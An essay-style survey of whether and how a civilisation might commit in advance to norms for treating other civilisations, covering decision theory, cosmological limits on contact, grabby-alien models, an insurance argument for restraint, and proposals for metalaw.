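# Committing in Advance to Norms for Meeting Other Civilisations

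## Commitment, norms and the prospect of contact

A civilisation makes an advance commitment when it adopts a rule for how to treat other civilisations before it has met any. It might resolve, for example, to leave inhabited star systems alone, or to respect the values of any civilisation it meets as long as those values are reasonable. The idea draws on ethics, and on game theory and decision theory, which study when an agent gains by limiting its later choices. It also depends on cosmology, because the expansion of the universe limits which civilisations could ever meet.

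"Civilisation" here means any society, or any agent that succeeds one, that can act across interstellar distances, whether biological or mechanical. Two civilisations are in contact when they can affect each other, by signal, probe or presence. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, use "contact" more broadly, for any way in which extraterrestrials affect humanity, including the mere detection of a distant signal. The narrower sense suits this subject better, because norms for how civilisations treat each other have little to govern until they can affect each other.

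### Why an agent would bind itself

A commitment is a step an agent takes now to make a later action certain, or at least more likely, even if by then the agent would rather do something else. It is odd to want this. The usual illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, which is based on a case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about a traveller stranded in a desert.

LessWrong's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* gives a version of the problem in which a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a car pulls up. The driver is wholly selfish and extremely good at reading faces. He will drive the traveller to town only if the traveller will really pay him $100 from a cash machine on arrival. The traveller is selfish too, and because the rescue comes before the payment, he will have nothing to gain by paying once he is in town. He can foresee this in the desert, so he cannot honestly say he will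 pay. The driver sees this and leaves without him.

Philosophers call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best for the agent today includes a step that the agent will prefer to skip when the time comes. The traveller would gladly trade $100 for his life, but he dies because he will later be free to keep the money. Causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected results, does not help him. As Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains, a traveller who follows it knows that in town he will reason that nothing he does there can put him back in the desert. According to the entry on the AI Alignment Forum, evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are, fails in the same way. Someone already safe in town learns nothing good about his rescue by paying for it.

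The problem arises even if the driver sometimes misjudges who will pay. Suppose the traveller values his life at V and the ride costs c. The probability of rescue is p for people who will pay and q for people who will not. A payer can expect p(V − c) and a non-payer qV, so it is better to be a payer whenever p − q is greater than pc/V. If life is worth $1,000,000 and the ride costs $1,000, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of rescue is enough, and a driver who is only slightly good at reading faces would produce that difference.

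The traveller lacks a credible commitment, one that others have good reason to believe he will keep. A sincere traveller dies just as a cheat does if others cannot tell that he is sincere. He can gain credibility in two broad ways. One is to change the later situation, say by handing over a deposit or signing a contract that a court will enforce, so that paying is still the better choice once he reaches town. The other is to be the kind of agent that carries out its plans regardless. Philosophers still dispute whether a rational agent can be like that. The dispute is part of the literature on dynamic choice problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes as problems that arise because an agent's choices are spread out over time. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys the arguments that a rational agent can be like that. Some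 philosophers hold that it is often rational not to reopen a settled question. Others hold that we should assess the rationality of ways of deliberating rather than single acts, and that a good way of deliberating may call for an act that goes against one's preferences at the time.

A civilisation is in the traveller's position whenever it would benefit from others expecting it to show restraint, but would also benefit from abandoning that restraint when the time came to show it. The parallel assumes a real encounter in which one side learns something about the other. In acausal trade, by contrast, the agents never interact, and each acts on its reasoning about the other.

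### Norms, promises and treaties

A commitment binds an agent to a course of action, which a promise, a treaty or a norm can specify. A promise is made to a particular recipient, who acquires a claim to performance and can waive it. A treaty requires negotiation between at least two parties, each of which normally takes on duties in return for those of the others. A civilisation that has met nobody can make neither, because it has no one to address or bargain with. It can still adopt a norm, a general rule for a type of situation, because a norm applies to whoever turns up and one party can adopt it alone.

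The drawback is that nobody outside the civilisation holds it to its norm. No recipient can complain of a breach, and no partner can respond by withdrawing its side of the deal. A norm therefore depends more than a treaty does on whatever makes the civilisation keep its commitment.

### Who the others might be

In a contact with another civilisation, the party that arrives may well be something that an independently evolved species built, though most writing on contact has the species itself in mind. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, an essay on a discussion forum, assumes that the meeting will be between artificial general intelligences on both sides, and holds that whether they cooperate or fight depends heavily on what each values.

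Even if there are no aliens, a civilisation's own descendants could become strangers to each other. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that a civilisation spread over many galaxies for billions of years would have to reckon with its values drifting, perhaps so far that one might say new civilisations had replaced the original. He leaves open whether that would be for better or worse. Settlements that have grown apart in this way may be as foreign to each other as separate species. But unlike the parties to any other kind of contact, their founders could agree terms face to face before they leave.

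### Who can ever meet

The first limit is the speed of light. Baum and colleagues note that exchanging messages with a planet 50 light years away, which is close by galactic standards, takes a century. Another civilisation could also learn of humanity from stray radio signals and spend decades preparing before anyone on Earth knew.

At larger distances, a civilisation that expands quickly gives less warning than one might expect. Ord considers a civilisation whose frontier advances towards Earth at half the speed of light. By the time its first light arrives, the frontier has covered half the distance. For a frontier moving at almost the speed of light, detection and arrival nearly coincide. A civilisation could also delay any visible activity and stay hidden until it reached its neighbours. One would expect this under the dark forest argument, the claim that fear of attack makes silence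 the safest policy. Two expanding civilisations might therefore have very little time to bargain between noticing each other and meeting.

The expansion of the universe sets a harder limit. Galaxies outside our small group are receding, and under the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up, so a signal sent today can reach only a finite set of them. Ord calls this set the affectable universe. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those now observable. Most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025), and no one here will ever see them as they are today. The table gives the present distances that matter for contact.

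| Distance from Earth (billion light years) | What it limits, according to Ord |
|---|---|
| about 8 | The farthest point that a light signal sent now can reach and still return from |
| 16.5 | The farthest point that anything leaving now can reach |
| 33 | The farthest a civilisation can be today if its future reach is to overlap with ours |
| 79.4 | Beyond this, no civilisation can ever interact with our descendants, however early it began |

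The third row matters most for meetings. A civilisation 25 billion light years away can never affect the Earth, but its descendants and ours could still meet somewhere in between. These figures assume travel at the speed of light. If both sides travel at only half that speed, the limit for a physical meeting halves.

The limits also tighten with time. About three galaxies become unreachable every year. In roughly 150 billion years, nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together around the Milky Way. Similar groups elsewhere will be cut off at about the same time, so civilisations in different groups that have not met by then never will.

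All this could change if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, weakens over time. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), a review of recent results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, puts the evidence for changing dark energy at up to 4.2 sigma, depending on which supernova data are added. An earlier review, *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025), found a mild to moderate preference for changing dark energy, well short of ruling out the standard model. In one model in *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (2026), the acceleration is temporary and expansion eventually slows towards a standstill. Signals could then in principle cross any distance, given enough time, and far more civilisations could meet. The data favour that model over the standard one weakly at best.

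### When contact might come

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of the time to contact. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, prevent newcomers like us from arising there, and last unless another grabby civilisation displaces them.

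Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. Suppose that life must pass n "hard steps" on the way to technology, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing one such step within time T is roughly proportional to T, and the chance of passing all n is proportional to T to the power n. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Since 95 per cent of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, most advanced life ought to appear around long-lived stars in the far future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that arises in empty space has to do so before then.

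The model has three inputs:

- **The power n.** The timing of events in Earth's history suggests a middle value of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12.
- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** The authors treat humanity's own date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin.
- **The speed of expansion.** Slow expanders would show up as huge patches in the sky. Nobody sees any, whereas fast expanders would mostly arrive soon after their light. The authors conclude that grabby civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light.

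Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, and that our descendants, if they expand too, could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In one scenario, with n (the number of hard evolutionary steps) at 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of outcomes runs from about 490 million to 2.2 billion years, and one case in a hundred falls below 19 million. Such meetings would come long before cosmic expansion isolated civilisations from one another. We should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy only if more than ten thousand quiet civilisations arise for each one that turns grabby.

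Tristan Cook replicated and extended the model in 2022, with wide uncertainty over eight parameters, and found that the likelihood of grabby civilisations in the region our descendants could affect depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, one reasons as if picked at random from all possible observers, which favours theories with many observers like us. Cook then finds it nearly certain that the region contains grabby civilisations. Under the self-sampling assumption, one reasons as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, which favours theories on which we are typical. If that class is observers in civilisations that have not yet expanded, Cook is about 85 per cent confident that the region contains no grabby civilisations.

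Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption too, so this second result contradicts theirs. Cook attributes the conflict to a switch of reference class. Hanson's group infers many hard steps by comparing Earth with planets of similar lifespan, but calls humanity early by comparing it with life on all planets, including very long-lived ones. Cook argues that, with a consistent comparison, the evidence points to fewer hard steps or shorter-lived habitable planets, and the puzzle that the deadline was meant to explain mostly disappears. Hanson replied, and Cook stood by the criticism but conceded that his own starting assumptions about the number of steps had been naive. The second result is also fragile, because anyone certain that planets around long-lived stars can host advanced life should expect other civilisations even on the self-sampling assumption.

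Cook prefers to ask how to act rather than what to believe. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, has the most influence in worlds with many copies of the same decision, so should act as if grabby civilisations almost certainly exist. An average utilitarian should act as if they probably do not exist, unless trade with them is likely to bring large gains.

Other critics dispute the hard steps themselves. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that humans appeared late in Earth's history because the planet's surface took billions of years to become fit for them, and that no improbable steps were involved. They do not claim to have refuted the older model. If they are right, Hanson's dates lose their basis, but contact is hardly less likely, because their account makes life like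 ours more probable than the hard-steps model does.

A calculation that doesn't rely on hard steps points the same way. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculates how often self-spreading technology must arise to have filled half the universe by now. If the first launches were possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, it need arise in only one galaxy in a million when spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, or one in a billion when spreading near the speed of light. These figures are thresholds, and the true rate is unknown. Kipping finds, as Cook did, that what our own existence implies about that rate depends on the anthropic assumption. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine expansion could be too faint to notice. If so, the absence of visible aliens is weak evidence that expansion is fast, which makes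 the speed estimate less reliable. Hanson and colleagues also allow for this possibility.

A commitment can make sense before any of these disputes is settled. Let p be the chance of contact, G what a civilisation gains at contact from having bound itself, C what it then loses by keeping the norm, and K what it must give up beforehand to make the commitment. Binding itself is worthwhile when p(G − C) is greater than K. The civilisation loses C only if contact happens, so a low p reduces the expected loss and the expected gain in the same proportion, and p matters only relative to K. If K is a thousandth of G − C, a chance of contact above one in a thousand is enough. Even Cook's pessimistic self-sampling result gives a chance of about 15 per cent, before counting any settlements of our own that drift apart.

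## Why not knowing who will be stronger gives a reason to commit early

When two civilisations of unequal strength meet, the stronger decides what happens to the weaker. A civilisation that has met nobody cannot tell which it will be. It can therefore treat a norm of restraint as a kind of insurance, which would limit what it could do if it turned out to be the stronger but help protect it if it turned out to be the weaker.

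### The insurance model

Suppose two civilisations will one day meet, and the resources they can reach between them total 1. The stronger will take everything unless there is a norm under which it leaves the weaker a tenth. Each civilisation values a share at its square root, so a share of 0.9 is worth about 0.95 and a share of 0.1 about 0.32. The first tenth is therefore worth about six times as much to a civilisation as the last tenth.

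At even odds, a civilisation without the norm expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50. With the norm it expects 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.32, or about 0.63. The gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 25 per cent of all resources without the norm, and 40 per cent with it. The norm moves resources from the outcome in which the civilisation would hardly miss them to the outcome in which it would otherwise have nothing, without increasing the total.

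Both civilisations can gain from the norm even if one is more likely to be the stronger. If a civilisation's chance of being the stronger is w, its expected payoff is w without the norm and 0.95w + 0.32(1 − w) with it. The payoff is higher with the norm when w is below about 0.86. Since the other side's chance is 1 − w, both gain as long as neither has more than about an 86 per cent chance of being the stronger.

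Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which two great powers race for a decisive lead in artificial intelligence. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both powers value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each power would value the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000. Either power should accept that split unless its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent.

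### Which values make the insurance worth having

The argument so far depends on value rising with the square root of resources, or along some other curve that flattens as resources grow. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory essay on decision theory, calls agents with such preferences concave. A linear agent, which values every unit equally, gains nothing from the norm at even odds, because it expects 0.50 with or without it. At any other odds, one side gains what the other loses.

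Linear agents do gain if fighting destroys resources and the norm prevents the fight. If a war would destroy a fraction d of everything, each side gains d/2 at even odds. Once d reaches a tenth, even a civilisation certain of victory does no worse under the norm, because it would lose at least as much in the war as it gives up in peace. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* similarly argues that the risk of conflict sharply reduces the expected value of trying to grab a disproportionate share. This reason for restraint still holds after both sides know their strength, but it weakens as the gap in strength widens, since an overwhelming power may win while losing almost nothing.

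Linear agents can also gain by exchange if they want different things. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines one faction that needs planets rich in iron and carbon and another that needs stars for energy. Both do better by swapping than by keeping a random mixture. If two linear agents want exactly the same resources for incompatible purposes, each is indifferent between a guaranteed fraction of the resources and an equal probability of getting them all.

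Convex agents, for whom each further unit is worth more than the last, do worse with the norm. If value is the square of one's share, a civilisation with an even chance of being the stronger expects 0.41 with the norm and 0.50 without it. Such a civilisation would prefer the norm only if its chance of being the stronger were below 5 per cent. Tomasik's example is an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. It would rather have an even chance of getting all the matter it could reach than be sure of getting half, because it could use all of it to build one enormous brain. Tomasik suspects that such agents are rare.

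*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes the other extreme, "resource-satiable" values, which a modest share of resources can mostly fulfil. If a civilisation needs only 1 per cent of everything, a norm that leaves the weaker side a tenth satisfies it completely, whether it turns out stronger or weaker. The paper argues that in a very rich future, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. It calls this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity". For an extremely rich state, going from giving nothing to giving 0.1 per cent of its income could matter more than going from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

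Concave values may be common. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would much rather have certain power over their own life than a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives. Tomasik adds that someone who wants a single immortal copy of herself, or simply the survival of humanity, needs very little by cosmic standards. But a society content with one solar system has less reason to spread across galaxies, so the civilisations that expand, and are therefore more likely to be met, may lean towards linear values. Even so, a satiable society might expand for safety. And because a linear agent at even odds loses nothing in expectation by adopting the norm, a small satiable faction within a mostly linear civilisation could be enough to sway it.

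If the two sides differ in their attitude to risk, a norm that asks more of one than the other can benefit both. Forethought compares this to ordinary insurance, in which a party that minds risk less takes it on from one that minds it more. Suppose one civilisation values resources by their square root and would leave the other three tenths if it won, while the other values them linearly and would leave one tenth. At even odds, the first has an expected value of about 0.58 and the second 0.60, compared with 0.50 for each if the winner took everything. But they would need to know each other's values to set these terms, and civilisations that have never met don't know them.

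### What has to link the two choices

The example compares a world in which both civilisations adopt the norm with one in which neither does, but each civilisation controls only its own choice. If it adopts the norm and the other does not, its expected utility at even odds falls to 0.47, because it gives when it wins and receives nothing when it loses. If the other adopts and it does not, its expected utility is 0.66. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each civilisation does about 0.03 better by staying out whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither adopts than if both do.

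The argument therefore works only if one side's adoption is tied to the other's, for example by commitments that each can check or by a similarity in how the two reason. In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, two superintelligences strike this bargain without exchanging a message. An imperfect tie can be enough. If each side is equally likely to be the stronger, adopting a norm that leaves the weaker side a tenth is worthwhile if doing so makes the other side at least 16 percentage points more likely to adopt it too.

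Smaller concessions need a weaker tie. The table gives the figures for square-root values. Its third column assumes that either both sides adopt the norm or neither does, and its last column assumes even odds.

| Share left to the weaker | Expected utility at even odds if both adopt | Highest chance of being the stronger at which the norm still pays | Rise needed in the other side's chance of adopting |
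|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.71 | 71% | 41 points |
| One tenth | 0.63 | 86% | 16 points |
| One hundredth | 0.55 | 95% | 5 points |
| One thousandth | 0.52 | 98% | 1.6 points |

Leaving the weaker civilisation a thousandth share provides little insurance. But if each side is equally likely to be the stronger, committing to leave that share is worthwhile even if one side's choice has only a slight bearing on the other's. A civilisation 98 per cent sure of being the stronger would still commit if doing so guaranteed that the other side would too.

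### Why the commitment has to come first

Once both sides know which is stronger, this reason to commit disappears. The stronger civilisation gets a utility of 1 from keeping everything and 0.95 from sharing, so it keeps everything. The weaker would accept almost any terms but has nothing to offer in return. Forethought compares this to insuring a house against lightning, which is only possible while the house is still standing.

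The norm is also harder to keep than an ordinary insurance policy. A householder pays the premium before knowing whether there will be a fire, but the stronger side has to make its concessions after learning that it is stronger, when it has least reason to make them. It is then like the hitchhiker who has reached town, so a resolution made in ignorance achieves nothing unless it still binds afterwards. Others learn little about a civilisation from a norm it adopts after finding out that it is weak, since by then it gives up nothing by adopting it.

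The timing is clearer with a chain of three civilisations, A, B and C, in rising order of strength, where B reaches A before C reaches either of them. Without a norm, C ends up with everything. With it, A and B each keep a tenth and C has eight tenths. C has spared the other two without being spared itself, so its utility is 0.89 instead of 1, and in hindsight it has gained nothing from the norm. Before the first meeting, though, each civilisation had a one in three chance of being the strongest, and the norm raised each one's expected utility from 0.33 to 0.51.

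When B defeats A, its chance of being the strongest of the three rises from one third to two thirds. Even so, it expects 0.70 with the norm and 0.67 without it, so it still has reason to want the norm in force when C arrives. In a universe with an unknown number of civilisations, this reason can last through several victories. If strengths are independent draws from the same distribution, a civilisation that has outmatched k others has a (k + 1)/(k + 2) chance of outmatching the next. On the two-party figures, it has reason to leave a tenth until its sixth victory.

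Civilisations may also learn their relative strength gradually. Forethought measures what such learning costs in its example of the two powers. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the smallest guaranteed amount it would take in place of its chance of winning:

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4w) − 10^(4(1 − w))

At even odds the surplus is 98 per cent of the total. It falls to 60 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, 37 per cent at a 95 per cent chance, and 9 per cent at a 99 per cent chance. A rational forecaster cannot expect its estimate of these odds to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted the estimate. But the estimate will move, and because the surplus falls faster as the odds become more uneven, waiting reduces the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds.

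With a fixed norm, by contrast, neither side loses anything by waiting if news shifts the odds from 50 per cent to 80 per cent, because both still want the norm that leaves the weaker side a tenth. If the news takes one side past 86 per cent, that side no longer wants the norm, and it is lost. A civilisation that waits cannot know which observation will do this. Where frontiers advance at nearly the speed of light, most of the news about a rival may arrive only shortly before the rival does.

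### Real and imagined veils

Philosophers have long used ignorance of one's own position to work out what is fair. In John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imaginary people choose the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the veil hides their personal characteristics, their idea of a good life and their historical circumstances. Rawls argued that they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule called maximin. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar thought experiment in the 1950s, but his chooser assumes an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility.

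If each civilisation's utility is the square root of its share, an even split is best under both Harsanyi's rule and maximin. If utility is linear, Harsanyi's chooser is indifferent between all splits, and if it is convex, the chooser prefers winner-takes-all. Under maximin, the even split is best in all three cases. The insurance argument follows Harsanyi's reasoning, so it depends heavily on how much agents value extra resources.

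Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. A civilisation that followed it would insist on an even split even if it were 99.9 per cent sure of being the stronger. But Rawls meant the rule for parties who have no idea of the odds, and a civilisation that has never met another may be in that position. Treating complete ignorance as a 50 per cent chance is also disputed. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects a recent version of this step by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which the parties reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The insurance argument still works under much of this doubt, because it requires only some confidence that w is below 0.86, but it fails for a civilisation that lacks even that confidence.

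Bostrom and colleagues apply Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance" to real uncertainty, since nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI or where. This uncertainty gives even a selfish agent a reason to share. The argument also does not require anyone to compare one being's welfare with another's, as the utilitarian reading of Harsanyi's result arguably does. Each civilisation compares only its own prospects with and without the norm, which helps when the other party may have a wholly unfamiliar kind of mind. But unlike the parties behind Rawls's veil, a civilisation still knows its own values and can write a norm that favours them. The selfish reason to share also lasts only as long as the uncertainty. A civilisation that already knows it is the strongest can still be asked to imagine not knowing, but the thought experiment will move it only if it cares about fairness, because a purely selfish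 civilisation has no reason to honour a commitment it would have made but never did.

### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier tried to do without both the veil and the concern for fairness. He belongs to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contractarianism, the tradition descending from Thomas Hobbes in which self-interest leads people to accept moral rules. In Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the bargainers know who they are and what they can contribute. If each simply maximises its own utility, the outcome is often worse for everyone than another they could have reached.

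Gauthier's answer is to become a "constrained maximiser". Such an agent plays its part in a joint plan if the plan is reasonably fair, if everyone would do better by following it than by acting separately, and if it expects enough compliance from others to benefit. Otherwise, it maximises its own payoff. Two constrained maximisers who recognised each other would both adopt the norm and expect 0.63. If one of them instead met an ordinary maximiser and recognised it as one, it would decline to adopt the norm and expect 0.50 rather than 0.47. The argument therefore depends on agents recognising each other's dispositions. Gauthier assumes that agents are "translucent", so that others can judge their dispositions better than chance though not perfectly.

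One objection is that a civilisation may benefit from becoming the kind of agent that spares the weak, yet have no reason to spare them once it turns out to be the strongest, because by then it has already had whatever benefit the disposition could bring. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* separates Gauthier's claim that a disposition to cooperate can be rational from his account of which terms are fair. One can accept the claim about rationality without accepting Gauthier's terms, perhaps on McClennen's idea that a resolute agent carries out a plan because it has adopted it. Gauthier later revised his position, and by 2013 he had replaced constrained maximisation with a principle he called Pareto optimisation.

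A more important objection for contact is that Gauthier's agents cooperate only with those who have something to offer. His theory gives a powerful civilisation no reason to spare one it knows to be helpless. The insurance argument does give it a reason, but only before they meet, while it might still turn out to be the helpless one. So ignorance of rank gives a reason to adopt the norm, and constrained maximisation, if it is rational, explains why an agent would keep it.

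The insurance model and Gauthier's theory also start from different baselines. In the insurance model, the stronger civilisation seizes everything if there is no norm, so a norm that leaves the weaker one a tenth looks generous. Gauthier does not let bargainers keep what they gained by making others worse off, unless they did so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Under that rule, a weaker civilisation could claim roughly what it would have had if the other had never arrived, which might be all of its own territory. Critics doubt that a purely self-interested agent would accept the rule before bargaining begins.

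### A civilisation sure of its lead

A civilisation that puts its chance of being the stronger above 86 per cent will refuse to commit to leaving the weaker side a tenth. Forethought finds the same pattern in its example, where the leading side has some reason to hold out and the weaker side wants to settle early. It proposes that the weaker side offer the leader a larger share of the surplus for settling now. Civilisations that have not met cannot make that offer. The nearest substitute is to ask less of everyone, since a civilisation 90 per cent sure of its lead would still agree to leave a hundredth.

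Tomasik partly sides with the leader. If he expected a cause to grow, he would not settle early for small concessions on its behalf, and he compares the choice to a start-up's decision about whether to sell. His own example, Groupon, shows the risk of holding out. The company turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that.

Such confidence is also hard to justify before contact. If two civilisations are each 90 per cent sure of being the stronger, both will refuse the norm, and at least one of them is badly wrong. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, every expanding civilisation arises early compared with the lifetimes of most stars, so arising early in that sense is not evidence that a civilisation has a lead over those it will meet.

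### A civilisation that prefers to wait and learn

The more serious argument for delay is that a young civilisation may not be wise enough to decide. Forethought treats this as the main objection to early deals. It cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums. A civilisation could likewise decide that it has little use for a second galaxy and learn a million years later that it was wrong.

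The model gives some idea of how much a civilisation would lose by that mistake. Suppose it adopts the one-tenth norm believing that its values are concave, and they turn out to be linear. At even odds of being the stronger, it loses nothing in expectation. With a 70 per cent chance of being the stronger, it expects 0.66 instead of 0.70. If its values turn out to be convex, it loses more, expecting 0.41 instead of 0.50 at even odds.

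Among the safeguards Forethought suggests for early deals, a cap on how much anyone can sign away, for instance a tenth of their future claim, fits this purpose easily because small shares provide most of the insurance. An expiry date is riskier. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which arguably made it possible for states to sign before they knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. But if a norm between civilisations lapses after one of them has discovered that it is the stronger, that civilisation will not renew it.

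A clause that cancels the commitment if it proves to have been a mistake needs the most care. As Forethought notes, someone must then decide whether the civilisation misjudged at the time or merely regrets how things turned out. The strongest civilisation will always have that regret, and if regret is enough to release it, the commitment never protected the weaker side. A civilisation could safely let itself improve the norm as its understanding of ethics grows, but not reduce what it owes because it has learned that it is the strongest.

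## What the norm would ask, and which values count as reasonable

The insurance argument defines a norm only by the share of resources the stronger side leaves to the weaker. But a civilisation could leave its neighbour a tenth of the stars and still ruin the neighbour's home planet with a careless gift. A norm also has to specify which civilisations it protects, because few societies would promise in advance to respect a neighbour whose way of life depends on torture. Space lawyers have worked on the content of such rules since the 1950s, and political philosophers have tried to work out whose values others must respect.

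### Metalaw

In 1956 Andrew Haley, an American specialist in radio law, proposed rules meant to hold between all intelligent species, which he called "metalaw". *Making Outer Space Legal* (2025), a history of the idea, links it to Cold War diplomacy. Haley represented the American Rocket Society at the International Astronautical Congress and mediated with the Soviet bloc while the two sides disputed how to regulate outer space.

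Haley objected to the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like others to treat them. Robert Freitas explains the reasoning in *Xenology* (1979), a survey of possible extraterrestrial life and societies. Species that evolved separately will differ in body, mind and custom, so a species that offers another what it would want for itself may destroy the other species. Humans who welcomed visitors with warm, oxygen-rich air might poison them. Haley therefore proposed that each species find out how the other wants to be treated, and treat it that way.

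An early critic, S. W. Greenwood, asked what an astronaut should do if an alien wanted his ship, his equipment and his crew. Haley expected most other civilisations to be either so far behind humanity that humans could restrain them, or so far ahead that they would have nothing to fear and would be kind. Freitas (1977), in *The Legal Rights of Extraterrestrials*, objects that this defines the problem away. He would permit just enough force to prevent harm.

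Michael Bohlander (2021), in *Metalaw*, identifies a more basic problem. Under Haley's rule, each side must do what the other wants, so if they want incompatible things, the two duties cancel out. Bohlander adapts an example from the space lawyer Patricia Sterns, in which humans and aliens win a war as allies, and the aliens customarily enslave and eat defeated enemies. Under Haley's rule, the humans must join in because the aliens want them to, and the aliens must excuse them because the humans want to be excused. Although the rule works when each side's wishes concern only its own affairs, it fails where the two sides most need a rule, when both have wishes about the same thing.

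The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan tried to supply the missing detail in *Relations with Alien Intelligences* (1970). He assumed that the parties are alive, intelligent and conscious, with free will, empathy and some will to live, and that they exist in three-dimensional space and can detect each other. He then applied Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which permits only those principles of action that everyone could follow. A species that wants to live will not accept that it is inferior, and it cannot claim to be superior on a principle open to all, because then every species could claim the same. Fasan concluded that all are equal. Freitas lists the eleven rules he derived, in descending order of priority:

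1. No party may demand the impossible.
2. No party has to obey a rule if obeying would amount to suicide.
3. All intelligent species have, in principle, equal rights and value.
4. Each has a right to self-determination.
5. Each must avoid acts that harm another.
6. Each is entitled to its own living space.
7. Each may defend itself against harmful acts.
8. Preserving one species takes priority over developing another.
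9. Whoever causes damage must repair it.
10. Parties must keep their agreements.
11. Helping another species is an ethical duty, not a legal one.

The order of the rules matters as much as their content. Rule 5 is the first to impose a real duty towards others, but rule 2 overrides it, so a civilisation may harm another if the alternative is its own death. Under rule 8, one side's growth must give way to the other's survival. Bohlander warns that the right of self-defence, combined with the priority of preserving one's own species, could justify exterminating another. No court exists to decide whether a threat was serious enough to justify such harm.

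Freitas rejects the Kantian foundation. Kant sorted beings into rational and non-rational, but there might be several higher levels of mind. Freitas thinks a rule for equals can't govern dealings between minds at different levels, just as it can't govern our dealings with a beehive. He starts instead from the observation that living things build order out of disorder. Under his "Principal Thermoethic", all living beings should minimise the total entropy, or disorder, of the universe. They therefore have duties to avoid destroying order, to preserve it and to create it, in that sequence.

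His scheme overturns much of Fasan's. The more order a being embodies, the more rights it has. A "Rule of Submission" requires each species to accept what a more ordered one does to it, provided the information gained outweighs the entropy suffered. Another rule permits a species to commit suicide if the universe gains more order than the species loses.

The physics does not support this. Living things stay orderly by releasing heat and waste, which raises the entropy of their surroundings by more than they lower their own. Taken literally, minimising total entropy would favour a universe with less life in it. Freitas presumably means something like complexity or stored information, but then the two sides would have to settle rights by agreeing on how to measure it, and the more advanced side would probably do the measuring. The scheme also fails as insurance, because a civilisation would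 get the fewest rights if it turned out to be the weaker one.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Almost every version of metalaw forbids harm. In 1969 the space lawyer George Robinson asked who decides what counts as harm. If humans decide, the standard is a human one, but if the aliens decide, humans have no say in a relationship they are part of. Robinson's own rule was that nobody should unilaterally disrupt the ecosystem of an alien sentient being. The word "unilaterally" makes consent part of the test, but asking for consent requires contact, which may itself do damage.

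A partial answer is to let each civilisation decide what counts as harm within its own living space. The acting side would use its own best judgement everywhere else. This would resolve many cases, but it would create a dispute over boundaries. It also would not help with harms that need no trespass, such as a radio message that demoralises the people who decode it.

Bohlander concludes that it is premature to propose laws for the cosmos, because only humans have contributed to the work and human behaviour is their only evidence. He denies that an advanced civilisation must be an ethical one, and points out that the Nazis drew on one of the most advanced scientific communities of its time. He also expects power to shape any encounter, as it does human diplomacy. He therefore wants lawyers to work out instead how humanity ought to respond to an encounter, using human rights law as a guide.

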